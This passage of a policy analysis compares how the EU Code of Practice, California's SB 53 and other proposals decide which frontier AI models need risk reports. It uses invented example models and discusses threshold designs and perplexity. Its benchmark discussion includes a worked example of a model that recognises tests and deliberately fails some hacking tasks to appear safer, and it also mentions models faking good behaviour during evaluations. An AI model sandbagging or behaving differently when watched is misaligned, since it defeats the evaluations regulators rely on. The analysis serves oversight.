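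Averaging several tests can also hide many of the differences between models that a regulator needs to see. *DeepSight* (2026) evaluated 14 models on nine measures of severe risk, including manipulation, deliberate underperformance and faking good behaviour during evaluations. The overall scores differed by only about 13 percentage points, but the models had very different strengths. No model came first on more than two measures, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash ranked near the bottom overall but got the top score on one. These results support the Code's decision to compare models one risk at a time, but they also suggest that few new models will be at least as safe as their predecessors on every risk.

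Random error makes the result even less certain for models near the cut-off. On the 200-question test described earlier, the difference between the scores of two equally good models has a standard error of about five points. If the signatory must run four such tests and the new model may not score higher on any of them, an equally capable model has only about a one in 16 chance of passing (0.5^4, ignoring ties). A tolerance of five points would raise that chance to about one in two. But it would also raise the chance of passing for a model that is truly five points better on every test, from almost zero to about one in 16.

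A developer could also improve its chances of a favourable comparison by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. A model that is truly five points better than the reference model has about a 15% chance of scoring no higher on a single 200-question test. With three runs, each using fresh questions, the chance that at least one gives this result is 39%. The Code requires signatories to report all relevant results in the Model Report, but the AI Office would have to know about the other runs to notice that they were missing.

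Adding more questions to a test reduces random error, but it does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests. Siméon Campos, the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, warned in 2025 that this could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations".

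Comparing two models cancels out an error only if it affects both equally, and a newer model may recognise more of the tests. Suppose the reference model can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and tries its best on all of them. The new model can solve 50%, but recognises a quarter of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails those. It scores 37.5% and appears safer than the reference model, even though its greater ability and deliberate failures make it the kind of model that most needs a full investigation.

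The Code requires developers to check whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, as part of a 24-hour review before staff began using it. But a negative result is hard to interpret, because a model that can hide its abilities in one test might also hide them in the check.

### An older comparison test for medical devices

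Most regulated medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that this generally requires no evidence that the device is safe or effective. The committee concluded that the route could not become a reliable check on safety and recommended replacing it, as reported in Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). Some chains of comparison also start from devices with little evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and found no clinical data for any of the 11 in the regulator's public records. Two had been on sale since before 1976. The EU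 Code similarly accepts, for comparison, models from before July 2025 that never went through its process.

Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 examined what happens when the predicate is itself faulty. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* looked at 156 devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same type. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later as matched devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a recall by the end of 2020. The probability of recall was 9.31 percentage points higher for devices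 that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77), although only 0.8% of devices did so. These associations do not prove that faults passed from one device to the next, or that a full review would have prevented the recalls. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues found that devices that had gone through the stricter approval process had 2.7 times the hazard of recall, probably because that process is for more dangerous devices.

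The 510(k) analogy overstates some risks of comparing AI models and understates others. The 510(k) comparison decides whether a company may sell a device, while the EU Code's comparison only reduces some duties, and the signatory must still show that the model's risks are acceptable. American rules also allow a device with a serious recall to serve as a predicate, whereas a model with a comparably serious known flaw should lose its status as a reference model under the Code. However, a device manufacturer needs the regulator's clearance before selling the device, while an AI developer can use the Code's exemption without waiting for approval. Device regulators can also learn from decades of recalls which comparisons went wrong. There is no similar record for AI models, and a catastrophe could be the first clear evidence of a bad comparison.

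## The same models under each test, and rules that combine them

Five invented models show where the rules agree and where they part.

- A, the flagship: a large developer trains it with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it. It is more capable than any earlier model.
- B, the successor: the same developer releases a cheaper model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, that is no riskier than the flagship.
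- C, the distilled model: a small company trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. The total is 4 × 10^24 operations, including the compute used to generate the data, and the model is very good at hacking.
- D, the unguarded version: the flagship's developer keeps a copy of the flagship without safeguards for its own staff.
- E, the fine-tune: a start-up spends 10^23 operations adapting an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26.

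The flagship's developer has revenue above $500 million and has signed the EU Code. The small company and the start-up have little revenue and have never trained a large model.

| Model | California (SB 53) | EU | Internal-use proposal | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flagship | Public: transparency report with risk summaries, by release. State: confidential summaries of any internal-use assessments, every three months | Commission: notification within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25. AI Office: full Model Report by release, then updates every six months. Public: summary, if necessary | Regulator: safety case within 14 days, then every three months until release | Whether the EU report is due when staff first use the model |
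| B. Successor | Same as the flagship | Commission: notification. AI Office: Model Report by release, justifying the comparison with the flagship. No outside evaluation, six-monthly updates or public summary | Regulator: brief report, because the model is above 10^26 | How wide the safety margin in the comparison must be |
| C. Distilled model | None | Only the ordinary documents for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates it | Probably none | Whether one dangerous skill is enough for designation |
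| D. Unguarded version | State: confidential summaries of any internal-use assessments, every three months. Nothing public | AI Office: no separate report, or a full Model Report if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Regulator: safety case within 14 days, then every three months | Whether internal use counts in the EU, and whether California requires a separate assessment |
| E. Fine-tune | Probably none | None | None | Whether the start-up is a "frontier developer". If so, it owes a basic public report by release |

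California also requires the flagship's developer to report incidents involving any of its three models. New York and Illinois will require much the same documents from January 2027.

### Where the rules diverge

The flagship needs a full report under all three sets of rules, which differ mainly in when the report is due. Suppose its developer realises on 1 November 2026 that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, staff start using the model on 1 February 2027, and the company releases it on 1 April. The developer must notify the Commission by 15 November, before it has a finished model to test. Under the internal-use proposal, a safety case would be due by 15 February if the 14 days run from first use. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are due on 1 April, although the AI Office may accept the full Model Report as late as 22 April. If the developer sent California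 its last internal-use summary on 31 January, the next is not due until the end of April, four weeks after the release.

For the successor, the EU's comparison mainly spares the developer an outside evaluation. The Code suggests 20 business days for this testing, so the developer could release the successor about four weeks earlier if testing would otherwise have delayed it. The exemptions from publishing a summary and from six-monthly updates save much less work. The developer must publish risk summaries in California anyway, and the updates might not have been required for the successor, since it may not be among the developer's most capable models.

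California offers no such saving, but an exemption there would spare the developer little more than writing a few summaries that resemble the flagship's.

The distilled model is the most worrying of the five, because it could help with a serious cyberattack and nobody has to tell a regulator about this ability. Its compute is a twenty-fifth of California's threshold. The California Legislature anticipated such models in its findings but left them to future legislation. In the EU, the small company must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, but neither document has to address hacking.

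The Commission could designate the distilled model, but it would first have to learn about it, probably from users or outside researchers after release. It would then have to decide whether matching the most advanced models in only one capability is enough to meet the AI Act's definition, which does not settle the question.

Lowering the fixed threshold would be a clumsy fix. California would have to cut it 25-fold to cover the distilled model, which would also bring in many models with no dangerous skill. Another company could still distil a similar model with half the compute and stay below the new threshold.

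Rules tied to release miss the unguarded version. California requires no public report on it, though it is at least as dangerous as the flagship in the hands of anyone who can use it. But SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". If the company assesses the flagship and its unguarded version together, the state might receive only a sentence or two on the unguarded one.

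In the EU, the AI Office could learn something about the unguarded version from the flagship's Model Report, because the Code requires evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities, and testers often use a version that doesn't refuse requests. But the report would not necessarily include how many employees have access to that version. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer could not use the flagship as a baseline to shorten the unguarded version's report, because the missing safeguards are a known difference that could materially increase the risk.

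The proposal from Delaney and colleagues handles this model best. The model would be in scope because it lacks safeguards, and the safety case would have to address the employees who can use it. They suggest evidence such as the number of people with each level of access, the company's security vetting, its monitoring, and how much more the model helps with weapons than public models do. They recommend sending this material to regulators in a confidential annex, since a published account could guide a malicious insider.

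The guide's test would also seem to cover the distilled model while the small company that developed it was using it in-house, since the company has never released anything as dangerous. But the guide is mainly for safety teams at frontier developers, and a small company has no particular reason to follow it.

The fine-tuned model has a frontier model's training compute, but probably no one has to report on it. The start-up added a two-thousandth of the original model's compute, far below the one-third at which it would normally become the provider in the EU. The original developer must report on its own model but not on the start-up's version. That is sensible if the start-up taught the model to draft insurance letters. But if it removed the model's refusals, it created a new danger to the public that the regulator receives no new report about.

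### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators could combine the tests differently, or replace them. The next table applies four designs to the same models, under two assumptions. The first is that each rule also covers models used in-house. The second is that a light fine-tune makes the start-up responsible only under the capability rule, which puts the duty on whoever offers a dangerous model.

| Design | Flagship | Successor | Distilled model | Unguarded version | Fine-tune |
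|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations for scope, comparison for depth | Full report | Short report | None | Full report | None |
| Above a tenth of the largest known training run | Full report | Full report | None | Full report | None |
| Developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Full report | Full report | None | Full report | None |
| Dangerous capability above a set level | Full report | Full report | Full report | Full report | Full report, if the original is capable enough |

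#### Compute for scope, comparison for depth

The EU already uses this combination, though with a lower threshold. California could adopt it by letting the successor's developer refer to the flagship's report and describe only what has changed. This would fit the California Legislature's statement that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

Both steps can only remove models from scrutiny. Suppose 100 models are above the threshold and ten of them are dangerous, while another five dangerous models are below it. If the comparison wrongly excuses one of the ten, the regulator gets full reports on nine of the 15 dangerous models. A perfect comparison would raise that to ten, but better benchmarks and wider margins could not add the five below the threshold.

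Defenders of a relative-risk test can reply that it may add duties as well as remove them. A law could require a short report on every model above the compute threshold, and a full report on any model, whatever its compute, that its developer finds riskier than everything it has already released. The Commission's power to designate models is another way to add duties. Neither approach would help much with a small company that has not tested its model and so has found no risk, but both would help with a large developer's smaller models.

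#### A threshold that follows the largest training run

According to SB 53's findings, legislation should "track the frontier" of AI research, which a fixed compute threshold cannot do for long. A moving threshold could cover every new model trained with more than, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

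This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above fixed thresholds would rise steeply, but that a threshold within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

But a moving threshold exempts models that are no safer than before. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would pass the successor's 1.5 × 10^26 operations after about eight months and the flagship's 3 × 10^26 after about 13. Another company could then train a model as dangerous as the flagship without having to report on it. Better training methods make this worse by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. At the Reason Foundation's rate of progress, that compute halves in 16 months. The threshold would rise about 8.5-fold in the same period, making it 17 times higher relative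 to the compute a dangerous capability requires.

The best answer to this is that a regulator with a small staff should concentrate on new dangers, which are most likely to appear in the largest models. By the time a second company matches the flagship model, the government has had a year to read the flagship's report and prepare. This is a decent argument for moving the threshold for long reports, but it applies poorly to incident reports, because an escape by a year-old model still matters.

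Setting a moving threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which a company may keep secret. The AI Office receives compute figures from developers and could announce a new threshold each year without revealing whose model it was based on. California would have to start collecting those figures before it could do the same. Without an annual announcement, a developer could not tell before training whether a rival's secret run had already raised the threshold, and the rule would lose the predictability that makes compute thresholds attractive.

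#### A threshold for companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate instead of which models. A company could be covered based on its annual spending on AI research and development. It would then have to account for how it trains, secures and uses its models in general.

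A company-based rule avoids several disputes in the five cases, such as whether the unguarded version counts as released and whether the successor is a new model or an update. If the flagship's developer had made the distilled model itself, a company-based rule could cover that model too, but SB 53 would not require a transparency report on it.

A spending threshold could also cover a company that trains many medium-sized models. At the rental price assumed earlier, training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million. A company could train ten of these in a year for about $420 million. Together they would use three times California's compute threshold, but none would be a frontier model. If the company also spent $600 million on staff and experiments, it would exceed a $1 billion spending threshold.

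SB 53's revenue test already makes it partly company-based. Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because a company with no revenue may still have the most dangerous unreleased model in the world. A federal bill that would allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems has the same weakness. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. But it counts only revenue from those systems, so a retailer's ordinary sales would not matter.

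A rule that applies only to big spenders doesn't cover the distilled model, however dangerous it is, because a small company made it for a few million dollars. As training gets cheaper, there will be more such companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is still defensible if the aim is to learn about new dangers early. A spending threshold identifies the companies that know the most, though it can miss dangerous models. A small company can usually distil a dangerous skill only after a large one has built a model that has it, so the large company's reports should give some warning. The warning would be short if the larger model's outputs were already on sale, and the government would need some other power to deal with the small company.

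#### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. It is the only one of the four designs that covers the distilled model. It would probably also cover the start-up's fine-tune, since a light fine-tune leaves most of the original's abilities intact, and the start-up might then have to write a long report on a model it barely changed. Lawmakers could avoid that by letting the start-up cite the original developer's report, if the regulator has one, and explain only its own changes.

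The level could be a score on a general index or on a test of one dangerous skill. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A general score would be a poor way to find the distilled model, because its mediocre chemistry and prose might lower the average enough to hide its hacking skill. Separate thresholds for hacking, biology and the other main risks would work better.

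The main objection to capability thresholds is that a developer cannot know before training whether the rule will apply. California's SB 1047 had this problem with its exemption for less capable models. A company that would rather not report can also run weak tests or none.

Companies could be required to test every model above a low compute threshold and to report only on those with high scores. Suppose every model above 10^24 operations had to take a standard hacking test. The distilled model, at 4 × 10^24, would have to take it, and a high score would lead to a full report. The workload looks manageable. Epoch had counted 324 models above 10^23, an even lower threshold, by mid-2025. If an official spent two days on each result, that many models would take 648 days, or about three years of one person's work. A company could still avoid the test by distilling a model with less than 10^24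 operations, but it would have less compute to work with.

The tests would be more reliable if the developer did not run them alone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI and give it the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring approval before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own reporting rules.

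### A California bill for the five fastest-moving labs

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker want to add a different kind of company-based rule. Becker's video announcement dated 4 December 2026, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, presents the aim as making AI safety keep pace with innovation, partly through greater transparency. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session.

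Leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they devote to safety work and how much to improving capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company may use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

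Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. If the flagship's developer were one of them, it would have to wait before using the flagship to train the successor, and its monthly reports might also cover the unguarded version. The bill would almost certainly not cover the distilled model or the fine-tune.

A rule that covers the top five companies does not need updating as training runs grow. However, it always covers five, whether two or ten companies are doing dangerous work. The fifth and sixth companies might also be nearly identical, but only the fifth would have to report.

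"Fastest" also differs from "most advanced". On Epoch's scale, a lab whose best model went from 1.0 to 2.0 in a year would have moved faster than a leader that went from 3.0 to 3.6, even though the leader's model would be far more capable. Focusing on speed makes sense for a bill about self-improvement, where the worry is that progress will become too fast for humans to oversee. But the ranking will need a definition, and each company will need to know before the month begins whether it is on the list.

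The reports would contain information that SB 53 does not collect. Monthly compute figures by purpose might show that a company has shifted half its chips from serving customers to automated research, which a total for training compute cannot show. A company would have some freedom in classifying the work, since training a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its usefulness. Independent verification should limit that freedom, although Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still being determined.

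The bill follows a November lawsuit in which Bonta's office alleged that OpenAI failed to adequately secure and monitor its model testing over the summer. According to Focal News, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents besides the breaches named in the suit, involving lost control of models or access to outside networks.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity would measure models more directly than compute does.

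Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki asks developers to commit to capability limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In the same passage, Pachocki also calls for shared transparency standards, but does not propose using perplexity to decide which models a developer must report on.

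Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity (pretraining loss) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876. If OpenAI's trend was near that figure in February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, it would reach 0.70 around spring 2027.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because it reflects better training methods. A developer that matched the flagship's pretraining with a tenth of the operations would have about the same perplexity. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute", though they were unsure it was the right metric.

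Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of his post, lists these drawbacks with figures.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on a capability index were 130, 133 and 140. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A rule that required reports on models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3.

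Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the figure by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly commented on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity on purpose while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about.

Finally, a limit on loss would push companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. This objection is much weaker against a reporting threshold, because a company that might redesign its training to escape a limit would be unlikely to do so just to avoid writing a report.

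Losses are also hard to compare across companies because each company measures loss on its own code and, as Davidmanheim points out, divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One developer's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, giving a loss of 0.77 per token, while the other's splits it into 1,600, giving 0.63. Only the second model would appear to fall below a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the discrepancy, and OpenAI staff responded that such adjustments were not hard. A regulator would still need a common text that no developer had trained on.

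Pachocki's wording allows other measurements, and Kaplan proposes measuring general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss would be most useful as a supplement to compute in deciding who must report. If a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but its loss matched that of the leading models, a regulator would have reason to look at its developer. Even this test might miss the distilled model, because a model can be mediocre at predicting text in general and still be very good at breaking into computers.
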